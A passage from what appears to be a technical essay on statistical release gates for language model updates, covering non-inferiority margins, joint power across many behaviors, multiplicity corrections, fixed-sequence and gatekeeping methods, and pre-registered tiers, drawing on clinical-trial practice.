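The permitted drops also add up, and no error budget prevents that. Ten releases that each lose 2 points on flattery would take a rate of 90% down to 70%. With 1,391 prompts, the gate would stop most candidates that lose nearly 2 points, but smaller losses get through, and they get through more often when the test uses more prompts. A candidate with a true drop of 1 point passes the flattery test 34% of the time with 1,391 prompts and 80% of the time with 5,564. Ten such releases lose 10 points in total, even though none of them is a false release.

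Biostatisticians call this bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug is allowed to be worse than the last approved one by up to some margin. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software with a margin of 5 points. The next table shows the sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) of the last approved version, under three choices of what to compare a candidate with.

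| Candidate compared with | Candidates slowly get worse | Candidates improve and worsen in turn |
|---|---|---|
| (First version, for reference) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The latest approved version only | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When candidates were compared only with the latest version, performance fell 7 points over about nine approved updates. Comparing them with the first version prevented that decline but did badly in the last column, because once the software had improved, a candidate much worse than the current version could still beat the first. Comparing with every approved version avoided both problems but was somewhat slower to accept large improvements. In a simulation where every candidate was clearly better, its average sensitivity over the period was 75.3%, against 77.1% for the latest-version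 rule.

A developer could instead set a cumulative budget, which limits the total drop across all releases. To keep ten releases within 2 points in total, each would need a margin of 0.2 points, and a margin ten times smaller takes 100 times as many prompts, or 139,100 per behavior. Testing each release against the original model with a margin of 2 points gives the same protection with 1,391 prompts per behavior. That number will rise as newer models disagree with the original more often, but about 3,900 would be enough even if they disagreed on a quarter of the prompts.

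The fixed reference therefore seems clearly better, with an added test against the incumbent to protect later gains. No further correction is needed, because the candidate has to pass both sets of tests. When the reference becomes too old to be useful, Lonkar requires a bridge test showing that the new reference is within a stated tolerance of the old one. The largest possible drop from the original is then the current margin plus all the bridge tolerances. With a 2-point margin and three replacements at 1 point each, it is 5 points, regardless of the number of releases. This limit holds only if the metric and the kind of prompt stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) makes a similar point about error budgets, which can fail when the data change over time.

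### The share of releases that are bad

Even with every correction, more than 5% of released models can be unacceptable, because that share also depends on how many candidates are unacceptable and how often acceptable ones pass.

Suppose many teams test 1,000 candidates in total, and 900 of them have dropped by exactly the margin on one behavior but are excellent on the rest. About 5% of these pass, so the teams release about 45 bad models. If the other 100 candidates are acceptable and half of them pass all 40 tests, the teams release about 95 models, of which 47% are bad.

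The next table repeats the calculation for other cases. Joint power is the probability that an acceptable candidate passes all the tests together.

| Unacceptable candidates | Joint power 80% | Joint power 50% | Joint power 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 9.1% | 33% |
| 90% | 36% | 47% | 82% |

These cases are pessimistic, since a candidate that regresses well beyond the margin passes less than 5% of the time. Still, if a gate blocks nearly all acceptable candidates, a large share of the few models it releases can be unacceptable. Screening out weak candidates on development prompts reduces that share, and so do larger prompt sets. A stricter significance level helps only if the developer also adds prompts to maintain joint power. With 90% of candidates unacceptable and joint power held at 50%, tightening the level from 5% to 1% reduces the share of unacceptable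 releases from 47% to 15%.

Feng and colleagues also tried to control a ratio of this kind directly. They divided the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of versions shown to be better than the previous best. They didn't divide by the number of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two equally good versions.

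## How power falls as behaviors are added

The last table assumed joint power of 80%, 50% or 10%. Joint power is far lower in the worked example. Each of the 40 tests has 80% power for an unchanged candidate, but the chance that the candidate passes all 40 is only about 1 in 7,500.

### Joint power for independent tests

The 40 prompt sets are separate random draws, and a lucky draw for flattery does not make a lucky draw for tone more likely. For any given candidate the test results are therefore independent, and the joint power is the product of the individual powers. If K tests have 80% power each:

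P(all K behaviors pass) = 0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8ᴷ

| Behaviors | Joint power | Average number of failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 33% | 1 |
| 10 | 11% | 2 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 4 |
| 40 | 0.013% | 8 |

The last column helps explain the result. An unchanged candidate fails each test 20% of the time, so it fails eight of the 40 on average, and a single failure blocks it.

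Drug trials have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Sample size determination for a specific region in multiregional clinical trials* describes it for Alzheimer's trials, where the type II error rate rises with each additional endpoint the drug must meet. Kunz and colleagues point out that even with two endpoints, where power falls from 80% to 64%, restoring it requires a substantial number of extra patients, and that a rare disease may not have enough of them.

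Low joint power also raises the share of released models that are unacceptable. If one candidate in ten is unacceptable, that share is 5.3% at a joint power of 10% and about 98% at a joint power of 0.013%.

Joint power is never higher than the power of the weakest test, so one noisy behavior can greatly reduce it. If the standard deviation for tone is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the tone test has only 44% power with 1,391 prompts. Adding prompts for the other 39 behaviors can't bring the joint power above 44%.

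### The power correction

The remedy is to apply a multiplicity correction to the false block rate and leave the significance level unchanged. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that this works, and they found no earlier discussion of it in the literature on online experiments.

Let β be the false block rate that the developer will tolerate, here 20%. The proof adds up probabilities in the same way as the correction for several candidates. The gate blocks an acceptable candidate only if at least one test fails, so if each test wrongly fails with probability β/K, then

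P(false block) ≤ K × β/K = β

With 40 behaviors, if each test wrongly fails an acceptable update at most 0.5% of the time, the chance that at least one test does so is at most 20%. Each test therefore needs 99.5% power. The threshold for passing stays at a p-value of 5% or less, so the higher power comes from testing more prompts.

For a behavior with standard deviation σ, margin m and true change δ, the earlier formula for the number of prompts becomes

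n = ((z_level + z_power) × σ / (m + δ))²

As before, z_level is 1.645. The value of z_power depends on the power that each test needs, and it rises from 0.842 for 80% to 2.576 for 99.5%. The sum m + δ is the distance between the candidate's true change and the limit. For an unchanged candidate δ is zero, and the distance is the full margin of 2 points:

n = ((1.645 + 2.576) × 0.3 / 0.02)² ≈ 4,008

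The number of prompts needed per behavior has risen from 1,391 to about 4,000. The next table shows the number needed for other numbers of behaviors, with a 5% level and at least 80% joint power for an unchanged candidate.

| Behaviors | Power needed on each | Prompts per behavior | Relative to a single test | Prompts in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1,391 | 1.0 | 1,391 |
| 5 | 96% | 2,594 | 1.9 | 12,970 |
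| 10 | 98% | 3,078 | 2.2 | 30,780 |
| 20 | 99% | 3,548 | 2.6 | 70,960 |
| 40 | 99.5% | 4,008 | 2.9 | 160,320 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 4,603 | 3.3 | 460,300 |

The number of prompts needed per behavior grows slowly because large errors are rare under a normal distribution. With 1,391 prompts, an unchanged candidate is 2.5 standard errors above the limit. With 4,008 prompts, the standard error shrinks from 0.80 to 0.47 points, and the same candidate is 4.2 standard errors above the limit. The extra 1.7 standard errors cut the chance of a wrong failure from 20% to 0.5%. The multiplier grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of behaviors, so going from 10 to 100 behaviors increases it by only about 50%.

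The total number of prompts grows faster than the number of behaviors, because each behavior needs its own prompts and the number needed per behavior also rises. Forty behaviors need 115 times as many prompts as one, which gives teams a reason to keep the list short. Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters hesitate to make a metric a guardrail if it would require too large a sample. But if the team still looks at that metric when it decides, leaving it out of the formal test saves nothing and makes the risk harder to manage.

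Dividing β by the number of behaviors gives slightly more joint power than the 80% target when the tests are independent, because 0.995⁴⁰ is 82%. *Sample size estimation using a latent variable model* (McMenamin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) instead solves for the z_power that gives exactly the desired joint power. For 40 independent behaviors, it is 2.539, which requires 3,938 prompts per behavior. This reduces the number of prompts by less than 2%, so the simple division is good enough unless the tests are strongly correlated.

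### Candidates that are slightly worse

The calculations so far assume that the acceptable candidate has no true change on any behavior. Few updates will meet that assumption, and even small true drops greatly increase the number of prompts needed, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the true drop and the margin. If every behavior truly drops by 1 point, which is half the margin, that distance halves and the number of prompts quadruples, to about 16,000 per behavior and 641,000 in total.

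The next table shows what happens when all 40 behaviors share the same true change. The middle column uses the 4,008 prompts from before.

| True change on every behavior | Joint power with 4,008 prompts | Prompts per behavior for 80% joint power |
|---|---|---|
| +1 point | over 99.9% | 1,781 |
| 0 | 82% | 4,008 |
| −0.5 points | 7% | 7,126 |
| −1 point | about 1 in 5 million | 16,033 |
| −1.5 points | practically 0 | 64,131 |

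A uniform drop is an extreme case, but a few small drops also reduce power sharply. If one behavior drops by 1 point and the other 39 are unchanged, the joint power with 4,008 prompts is 56%. With five such drops it is 12%. All these candidates are acceptable by the developer's definition.

A plan based on zero change is therefore optimistic, unless the candidate is expected to improve on most behaviors. A developer who wants candidates with scattered 1-point drops to pass needs about 16,000 prompts for every behavior that might drop, since nobody knows beforehand which ones will. Alternatively, the developer could widen the margin to 3 points. A 1-point drop would then leave a distance of 2 points, so 4,008 prompts per behavior would again be enough, but the developer would also be accepting drops of nearly 3 points.

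A more lenient gate wouldn't remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues show that even under the gate based on point estimates, a candidate's chance of passing shrinks exponentially with the number of behaviors that are only a limited number of standard errors above their limits. With 1,391 prompts and a true drop of 1 point on all 40 behaviors, that gate passes the candidate about 1% of the time.

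### Correlated test results

Independence is the assumption that makes the product so small. When the tests tend to pass or fail together, joint power is higher. The simplest model gives every pair of tests the same correlation ρ, between 0 and 1. Let Zⱼ be the error in the observed change on behavior j, measured in standard errors. The model splits it into luck that all behaviors share, U, and luck that belongs to one behavior, Vⱼ:

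Zⱼ = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × Vⱼ

U and all the Vⱼ are independent standard normal variables. *Dunnett's and Tukey's procedures under mixed model covariance structures* (2026) uses the same split to reduce a problem with many dimensions to a much smaller one, and the same trick works here. A behavior passes unless its error is worse than −z_power. Once the shared luck has some value *u*, the tests are independent, and each passes with probability Φ((z_power + √ρ × *u*) / √(1 − ρ)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. All K pass with that probability raised to the power K. The last step averages over the possible values of *u*, weighted by the normal density φ:

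Joint power = ∫ Φ((z_power + √ρ × *u*) / √(1 − ρ))ᴷ φ(*u*) d*u*

The integral is one-dimensional however many behaviors there are, and a computer evaluates it quickly. The table below gives its values for 40 behaviors and an unchanged candidate. The rows for correlations of 0 and 1 are the limiting cases.

| Correlation between tests | 1,391 prompts per behavior | 4,008 prompts per behavior |
|---|---|---|
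| 0 | 0.013% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 91% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 96% |
| 1 | 80% | 99.5% |

Correlation raises joint power a great deal in relative terms, but with the smaller prompt set, an unchanged candidate still fails more often than it passes, even at a very high correlation of 0.8. With few tests, the effect is slight. In a simulated trial from *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases*, two outcomes had a correlation of 0.4 and 72% power each. Their joint power was 56%, compared with 52% if they had been independent.

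Correlation also changes how fast joint power falls on long lists. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (2026) derives the rate for equally correlated normal events. To leading order, the fall follows a power of the number of events, with exponent −(1 − ρ)/ρ, rather than an exponential. At a correlation of 0.5 the exponent is −1, so each doubling of the list would eventually halve joint power. A second term makes the fall gentler at realistic lengths. By the integral above, going from 40 to 80 behaviors with 80% power each lowers joint power from 19% to 13% at this correlation. With independent tests it would fall from 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 56 million.

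### When to expect correlation

Joint power for a given candidate depends on how the measurement errors are correlated across behaviors, not on how the true changes are related. If each behavior has its own independently drawn prompt set, the errors are unrelated even when the behaviors are closely linked. For example, a candidate that has become more eager to please may well do worse on both flattery and invented facts, but the errors in measuring those two changes are still independent.

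Errors become correlated when the tests share data. If the developer scores each answer to a customer for both tone and invented facts, an unlucky draw of difficult prompts can lower the candidate's scores on both. Drawing the prompts for several behaviors from the same documents may have a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 32 behaviors, joint power rose from 24% with separate examples to 96% when all the behaviors shared their examples. Sharing also reduces the number of prompts needed, because one answer serves several tests. But it only works where one kind of prompt suits several criteria, and a harmful request can't be used to test for false refusals.

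Shared data can also produce negative correlation. If one criterion rewards caution and another rewards a direct answer, a candidate that becomes more cautious on a prompt gains on the first and loses on the second. The integral doesn't cover this case, but the power correction does, because it holds under any form of dependence. With 4,008 prompts per behavior, joint power for an unchanged candidate is at least 80%, however the behaviors are correlated.

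Yang, Moerbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Power analysis for cluster randomized trials with continuous coprimary endpoints*, study trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. They prove that higher correlation between endpoints always raises the power of the intersection-union test, while higher correlation between patients in the same group always lowers it. Patients in the same group correspond to rewordings of one question within a single prompt set. Yang and colleagues applied their method to a diabetes prevention program in Kerala, India, with blood pressure measured in two ways as the endpoints. With 60 groups, the predicted power ranged from 67% to 99% depending on the correlations they assumed.

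This range makes it risky to plan on a favorable guess. Suppose the developer assumes a correlation of 0.5 between all 40 tests and chooses the prompt sets to give exactly 80% joint power. This takes about 3,300 prompts per behavior, a reduction of about 18%. If the results turn out to be independent, the joint power is 56%. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a low assumed correlation as the conservative choice. Kunz and colleagues note that planners often know very little about the correlation before a trial, and they study ways to estimate it while the trial is running. A model developer, by contrast, can estimate it from development prompts before the release test begins.

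As a compromise, Schultzberg and colleagues suggest dividing β by an estimated "effective number of independent tests," a method Nyholt proposed in genetics for large sets of related tests. For 40 tests with a common correlation of 0.5, the formula gives an effective number of about 30, and the developer needs about 3,820 prompts per behavior instead of 4,008. That is only 5% fewer, but the joint power is still 77% if the correlation turns out to be zero. For separate prompt sets, it seems best to assume independence and skip the adjustment.

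### What pairing saves

All these numbers assume that both models answer the same prompts. The variance formula shows how much that is worth. If A is the candidate's score on a prompt and B is the incumbent's, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

When the two models tend to succeed on the same prompts, their covariance is positive, and pairing subtracts twice that covariance from the variance of the difference. If the models answer separate prompts, the covariance is zero. For a behavior with a 90% success rate, each model's variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the variance of the difference is 0.18 with separate prompts. The paired variance in the worked example is 0.09, which halves the number of prompts each model must answer. Without pairing, each model would have to answer 8,016 prompts per behavior, and the two models would need different prompts, for a total of 16,033.

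Updates that change few answers benefit more from pairing, and Wang notes that the paired variance could in principle fall to zero. For an unchanged candidate, the number of prompts needed is proportional to the rate of disagreement between the two models. It is 4,008 at 9% disagreement and 5,344 at 12%, the median in Singh's collection of compressed models. At 2% it is 891, but the models would then disagree on about 18 prompts, too few for the normal approximation to be reliable, so the developer should use an exact test.

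Zhang and colleagues construct a case where pairing cuts the variance by a factor of 201. The incumbent's score has a standard deviation of 0.20, and the candidate's score has the same variation plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Taking the paired difference cancels the shared variation and leaves a variance of 0.02² = 0.0004. With separate examples, the variance is 2 × 0.20² + 0.02² = 0.0804. Real models are unlikely to match this closely, and a factor of about two seems more realistic for an ordinary update.

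If both models have variance σ² and their scores have correlation *r*, the paired variance is 2σ²(1 − *r*). *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common mistake, in which the analyst takes a sample size based on one model's variance and multiplies it by 1 − *r*. This omits the factor of 2, so the sample is half the size it should be. In a comparison of five standard tools, three made this mistake easy, though none calculated anything wrongly. Halving the sample weakens a single test, but it does far more damage when 40 behaviors must all pass. With 2,004 prompts per behavior instead of 4,008, joint power falls from 82% to about 2%.

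Having each model answer every prompt several times and averaging the scores also reduces the variance. Miller's formula for the number of prompts includes the number of repeats. Repeats reduce the noise from a model's randomness but not the noise from the choice of prompts, so they are most useful when new prompts are hard to obtain and answers are easy to generate.

### A guarantee without the normal distribution

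The normal formula is an approximation, and it needs a standard deviation that the developer has to guess in advance. Zhang and colleagues give a condition that requires neither. It rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values can stray from its true mean, using only the range of the values. If the difference on each prompt lies in a range of width W, then 80% joint power is certain when every behavior has at least

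n = W² / (2(m + δ)²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

prompts, where α is the level and ln is the natural logarithm. The proof has the same structure as the power correction. It caps the chance of a wrong failure at β/K for each behavior and adds up the caps, so dependence between behaviors doesn't matter.

The difference between two scores runs from −1 to +1, which makes W equal to 2. For the worked example:

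n = 4 / (2 × 0.02²) × (√ln 20 + √ln 200)² ≈ 81,300

That is about 20 times the 4,008 from the normal formula, or 3.25 million prompts for all 40 behaviors. Most of the gap comes from the variance. A condition that uses only the range has to cover the worst case, in which the two models disagree on every prompt and half the disagreements are losses. The variance is then 1 instead of 0.09, which multiplies the requirement by 11. The remaining factor of about 1.8 arises because Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of large errors less tightly than the normal distribution does.

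Pairing also does little to reduce the number of prompts the condition requires. Even if a candidate agrees with the incumbent on 99% of prompts, the score difference on any prompt can range from −1 to +1, so the condition requires the same 81,300 prompts as it would if they disagreed on half. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest exact tests or bounds that use the observed variance. For behaviors scored as pass or fail, with thousands of prompts and a disagreement rate near 9%, the normal formula should be accurate enough for planning.

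Their own experiment with small networks that recognize handwritten digits showed this loss of power. The release test used Hoeffding's inequality, with about 36 test examples and a margin of 3 points for each digit. To pass, a candidate had to beat the incumbent by about 38 points on every digit. Where the incumbent was right more than 90% of the time, even a perfect candidate would have failed. The test would have needed about 6,658 examples per digit to bring its allowance for error below the margin, and even then an unchanged candidate would have failed each test about half the time.

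## Testing behaviors in a fixed order or in tiers

When the 40-test gate blocks a candidate, the developer can't make a valid claim about any single behavior, even one with excellent results. Drug developers commonly test their many endpoints in an order chosen beforehand or group them by importance, and a model developer can do the same with behaviors. Testing in a fixed order lets the developer make some valid claims about a blocked candidate, but it never changes the release decision. Tiers make release more likely because fewer behaviors can block it.

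### Fixed-sequence testing

The developer lists the behaviors in an order chosen before the test and tests the first for non-inferiority at the 5% level. If it passes, the developer certifies that any drop in that behavior is smaller than the margin, then tests the next one, again at the full 5%. Testing stops at the first failure, and all later behaviors stay uncertified, whatever their p-values.

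The error to control here is the familywise error rate, the probability of certifying at least one behavior that has dropped by its margin or more. Grandhi, Guo and Romano (2016), in *Control of Directional Errors in Fixed Sequence Multiple Testing*, give a short proof that it stays at or below 5%. As with the frozen order of candidates, only the first bad one in the order matters. Call it behavior f. The developer can reach any other bad behavior only after certifying f, so

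P(at least one false certification) ≤ P(behavior f passes its test) ≤ 5%

The proof allows any dependence between the tests.

Two hypotheses that can't both be true can be tested in the same step, each at the full 5% level. For example, "too short" and "too long" are such a pair when average answer length has to stay within a band. *Testing hypotheses in order* (Rosenbaum, 2008) gives the general rule, and *A Rejection Principle for Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses* (2013) restates it.

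Each test can safely use the full 5% level because a non-inferiority test supports a claim in one direction only. If a developer instead tests each behavior for any change and then announces whether it rose or fell, every behavior with a tiny true change adds its own chance of announcing the wrong direction. Grandhi and colleagues show that if the tests may depend on one another in any way, the level has to halve at each step, which leaves about 0.01% for the tenth behavior. If the results are independent and normally distributed, each test can still use the full 5%.

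### The order cannot change the verdict

Release requires all 40 behaviors to pass. A fixed sequence reaches the end exactly when every p-value is at most 5%, which is also the condition for passing the intersection-union test. If one p-value is higher, the sequence stops there or earlier, and the developer keeps the incumbent. If flattery fails its test, moving it from first place to last changes how many tests the developer runs but not whether the candidate is released.

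The two methods can give different results. For example, five behaviors, in their fixed order, might have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.01. The fixed-sequence test certifies behaviors 1 to 3 and stops at the fourth. The intersection-union test certifies none, because it can only certify all five together and the largest p-value is 0.20.

Holm's method needs no order in advance. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 5%/5, 5%/4, 5%/3, 5%/2 and 5%, stopping at the first one above its threshold. Here 0.001, 0.004 and 0.01 pass, but 0.03 is above 2.5%, so Holm's method certifies behaviors 1, 2 and 5. The familywise error rate is at most 5%. If k behaviors are bad, all k are still on the list when the first false certification happens, so that certification requires a bad behavior's p-value to be at most 5%/k. Each of the k bad behaviors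 has at most a 5%/k chance of such a p-value, so the chance of any false certification is at most 5%.

Now suppose behavior 4 had a p-value of 0.04 instead of 0.20. The table shows which behaviors each method certifies in the two cases.

| Method | Behavior 4 at 0.20 | Behavior 4 at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 1, 2, 3 | all five |
| Holm | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Hochberg | 1, 2, 5 | all five |
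| Intersection-union test | none | all five |

In the second case, a developer using the intersection-union test would release the candidate. A developer who required all five behaviors to pass under Holm's method would block it, because the p-value of 0.03 is above the 2.5% threshold it has to meet.

The Holm gate is stricter than the intersection-union test but gives no extra protection in the worst case. A candidate that has dropped by exactly the margin on flattery and is excellent on everything else passes either one 5% of the time. Its other p-values are close to zero, so the p-value for flattery is the largest, and Holm's method compares the largest p-value with 5%. The Holm gate does reject acceptable candidates more often. With 40 independent behaviors and 4,008 prompts for each, an unchanged candidate passes the intersection-union test 82% of the time and the Holm gate about 78%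 of the time.

Holm's correction is suitable when a partial list of safe behaviors is enough, but the release gate requires every behavior to be safe. In the terminology of *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases*, Holm's correction tests an "OR" hypothesis and the release gate tests an "AND" hypothesis.

Hochberg's method uses the same thresholds but starts from the largest p-value. If that p-value is at most 5%, all the behaviors pass, so a gate that requires Hochberg's method to certify every behavior is equivalent to the intersection-union test. The FDA's guidance for drug developers, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), warns that Hochberg's method can exceed its intended error rate when some tests are negatively correlated. This affects the lists of certified behaviors when only some pass, but the release decision keeps its error rate because the intersection-union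 proof holds under any dependence between the tests.

### Claims about a blocked candidate

The power of the tests mostly determines which method certifies more behaviors. With 1,391 prompts per behavior, each test has 80% power for an unchanged candidate. A fixed sequence then certifies 4 of the 40 behaviors on average before its first failure, and Holm's method certifies about 14. With 4,008 prompts per behavior, a fixed sequence certifies about 36 on average and Holm's method nearly 40. A fixed sequence suits a short list, or one that starts with behaviors almost certain to pass.

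The FDA guidance illustrates the danger with two endpoints, the first with a p-value of 0.59 and the second with a p-value of 0.001. The fixed sequence can't certify the second because the first failed, although even a Bonferroni correction would have certified it. The guidance adds that developers often can't determine the best order in advance.

A developer could use development prompts to choose the order. *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses* (2017) simulated a similar approach, in which a screening step put two hypotheses in order before the test. It compared the fixed sequence with two methods that reserve half the significance level for the second hypothesis. No method was consistently best. The fixed sequence had a slight advantage when only the first hypothesis was false, which makes sense because it tests that hypothesis at the full 5% level.

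These claims have a narrow use in model updates. They apply to the candidate as tested, so they no longer apply once the team retrains it to fix the behavior that failed. They could support a limited release to a customer who depends only on certified behaviors. For most blocked candidates, the team would probably use the list to see what needs repair, and it can read the 40 p-values for that.

### Gates between groups of behaviors

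Gatekeeping extends the fixed sequence from single hypotheses to families of them. In serial gatekeeping, the developer tests the second family only if every hypothesis in the first passes. Under this rule, the FDA guidance allows the full level for each test in the first family and again for the second family as a whole, with Holm's method or another valid correction inside it. As before, if the first family contains a bad behavior, the developer reaches the second family at most 5% of the time. If it doesn't, only the second family can produce an error, and the correction limits that risk to 5%.

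In a model update, the first family is the release gate with its 40 non-inferiority tests. The second contains two improvements that the developer would like to announce, such as better code and better summaries. If a candidate passes the gate, the developer can test both improvements, splitting a 5% significance level between them, and the chance of any false claim in the whole procedure is still at most 5%.

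With parallel gatekeeping, the developer can test the second family once at least one behavior in the first family passes. If the first family has eight behaviors, the developer tests each at the 0.625% level (5%/8). Each pass adds 0.625% to the level available for the second family, up to the full 5% if all eight pass.

Goeman and Solari (2010), in *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control*, prove one theorem that covers Holm's method and both kinds of gate, under two conditions. First, certifying more behaviors must never make the threshold for a remaining behavior stricter. Second, if the developer has certified every sound behavior and no bad one, the chance of a false certification at the next step must be at most 5%.

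Parallel gatekeeping is a valid way to make claims but a poor release rule. The FDA guidance gives the example of a burn treatment that might speed up healing or reduce scarring, where either benefit would be worth having even if the trial failed to show the other. A release rule that required only one success among eight behaviors would accept a candidate that answers more factual questions correctly but has become worse on the other seven behaviors, and users would get all eight changes together.

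Requiring only a majority of passes has the same weakness. *Graphical approaches for the control of generalized error rates* describes a design for a heart failure drug in which at least six of nine endpoints must succeed before testing moves on. If a developer required 36 passes out of 40, a candidate that had lost 10 points on flattery would be accepted more than 99% of the time, provided the tests of the other 39 behaviors each had 99% power.

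### Passing error budget along a graph

A strict gate can waste error budget. *An Application of Graphical Approach to Construct Multiple Testing Procedures* works through a made-up trial that compares a high and a low dose of a new drug with an existing one. Each dose gets an error budget of 2.5% and must show non-inferiority before it can be tested for superiority. The high dose passes its non-inferiority test and both superiority tests. The low dose narrowly fails non-inferiority, with a p-value of 0.027, so its superiority results don't count, even though one has a p-value of 0.018.

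The high dose has finished with its 2.5% by then. If the plan had allowed it to pass that budget on, the low dose would have had 5% for its non-inferiority test and would have passed. Bretz, Posch and colleagues (2011), in *Graphical approaches for multiple comparison procedures*, describe a method for planning such transfers. Each hypothesis is a point in a diagram with its own level *a*ⱼ, and the levels add up to at most 5%. Arrows connect the points, and the weight gⱼₗ on an arrow is the share of *a*ⱼ that moves to hypothesis l once the data reject hypothesis j. The developer then deletes j and updates the rest:

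*a*ₗ becomes *a*ₗ + *a*ⱼgⱼₗ

gₗₖ becomes (gₗₖ + gₗⱼgⱼₖ) / (1 − gₗⱼgⱼₗ)

The second line redirects arrows that used to lead through the deleted point. If several hypotheses could pass at once, the order in which the developer takes them doesn't change the final list.

The earlier methods are special cases. In a fixed sequence, the first behavior starts with the whole 5%, and each arrow transfers the full level to the next behavior. In Holm's method with five behaviors, each starts with 1% and transfers a quarter of its level to each of the others. The fallback procedure lies between them, since each behavior starts with 1% but transfers its whole level to the next. In the example with 0.20 for behavior 4, the first three behaviors pass at 1%, 2% and 3%. Behavior 4 fails at 4%, but behavior 5 still has its own 1% and passes. The fallback procedure certifies four of the five behaviors, although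 behaviors 3 and 5 only just meet their limits.

No graph can make the release gate easier to pass than the intersection-union test does. The levels never add up to more than 5%, so each behavior is tested at a level of at most 5%. If a graph certifies all 40 behaviors, then all 40 p-values are at most 5%, and the candidate would also pass the intersection-union test.

### Blocking and advisory behaviors

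Tiers change the release rule. Suppose the developer designates 8 of the 40 behaviors as blocking, including unsafe compliance and invented facts. The other 32, including flattery and tone, are advisory. The developer tests and reports them, but a failure doesn't stop the release.

If the candidate is unchanged and the tests are independent, cutting the number of tests it must pass from 40 to 8 raises joint power from 0.8⁴⁰ to 0.8⁸ when each test has 80% power, and from 0.99⁴⁰ to 0.99⁸ when each has 99%.

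| Power of each test | All 40 behaviors block | 8 behaviors block |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.013% | 17% |
| 99% | 67% | 92% |

With 80% power per test, having eight blocking behaviors instead of 40 multiplies the candidate's chance of passing by about 1,260, but it still fails five times out of six, so tiers alone don't make up for underpowered tests. With 99% power, the chance of passing rises by 25 percentage points. Tiers are perhaps more useful for saving prompts. To reach 80% joint power, eight blocking behaviors need 2,924 prompts each, or about 23,400 in total, compared with 160,320 when all 40 are blocking. The advisory tests need prompts too, but the developer can choose how many.

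With tiers, the 5% cap on false acceptance covers only drops on the eight blocking behaviors, so nothing limits how often the gate accepts a regression on an advisory behavior. If a candidate is unchanged on the blocking behaviors and has lost 10 points on flattery, it passes the gate 92% of the time at 99% power, the same rate as a candidate with no loss. Adding prompts for flattery makes the loss more obvious in the report but leaves the gate no less likely to pass the candidate. A manager may read the report and stop the release, but then the error rate depends on that manager's judgment, and no calculation limits it.

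A developer who finds this too loose could let a failed test on any of the 40 behaviors block the update, but give the 32 less important ones a wider margin. With a margin of 5 points instead of 2, each of those 32 needs only 641 prompts for 99.5% power. Testing eight behaviors with 4,008 prompts each and 32 with 641 each takes 52,576 prompts, about a third of the original total. Joint power for an unchanged candidate is still at least 80%, and a candidate that has lost 5 points or more on any of the 32 passes at most 5% of the time. This seems better than a purely advisory tier, provided the developer can accept a drop of nearly 5 points on the less important behaviors.

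### Who sets the tiers, and when

The tiers have to be final before anyone sees the results. Suppose a team may move one failed behavior to the advisory tier after the test, and a candidate has regressed on unsafe compliance but is excellent on the other seven blocking behaviors. If the test catches the regression, the team moves unsafe compliance to the advisory tier and the candidate passes anyway. This raises the false release rate from 5% to almost 100%.

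Drug trials guard against this with a written plan. Under the FDA guidance, companies should name in advance all primary endpoints, which decide whether the drug works, and all secondary endpoints. They should not change the analysis plan once they know which patients received the drug. Zhang and colleagues likewise fix the list of behaviors and their margins before the release test begins. The same document should also assign each behavior to a tier.

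The team that trained the candidate is a poor choice to set the testing order or tiers, because it knows from development prompts which behaviors are weak and usually wants the candidate released. It would be safer to let the people accountable for harm from a regression decide, with the training team advising on cost. Those accountable people would also need to approve later changes, which should apply only to future candidates.

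Difficulty of measurement is a bad criterion for assigning behaviors to tiers. Some cancer trials do use it, making the time until the disease progresses the primary endpoint and survival secondary because an effect on survival is harder to demonstrate. If the drug fails on the secondary endpoint, the company loses a claim. But in a model release, putting a serious but noisy behavior in the advisory tier removes its protection altogether. Past stability isn't a good reason to demote a behavior either. Zhang and colleagues let a team concentrate on a few behaviors during development, but their final gate still checks every one, because an update can push a behavior toward its limit even if it was nowhere near that limit before.

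### Which tests to run first

The order of the tests can't change the verdict, but it can reduce the number of tests needed to reach it. One failure is enough to reject the candidate, so the developer can stop there. Each test keeps its significance level and its prompts, and the developer releases the same candidates as with a complete run, so the false release rate and the joint power stay the same.

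Let cⱼ be the cost of test j and qⱼ the probability that the candidate passes it. For independent tests, the expected cost is

c₁ + q₁c₂ + q₁q₂c₃ + …

For two neighboring tests, running test 1 first has an expected cost of c₁ + q₁c₂, and running test 2 first has an expected cost of c₂ + q₂c₁. Running test 1 first is cheaper when c₁/(1 − q₁) is smaller than c₂/(1 − q₂), so the developer should sort the tests by cost divided by the chance of failure, lowest first. Suppose human graders score tone at a cost of 10 units with a 30% chance of failure, and a program scores unsafe compliance at a cost of 1 unit with a 5% chance of failure. The ratios are 33 and 20, so the program's test goes first even though it is less likely to fail. The expected cost is then 10.5 units, compared with 10.7 in the reverse order.

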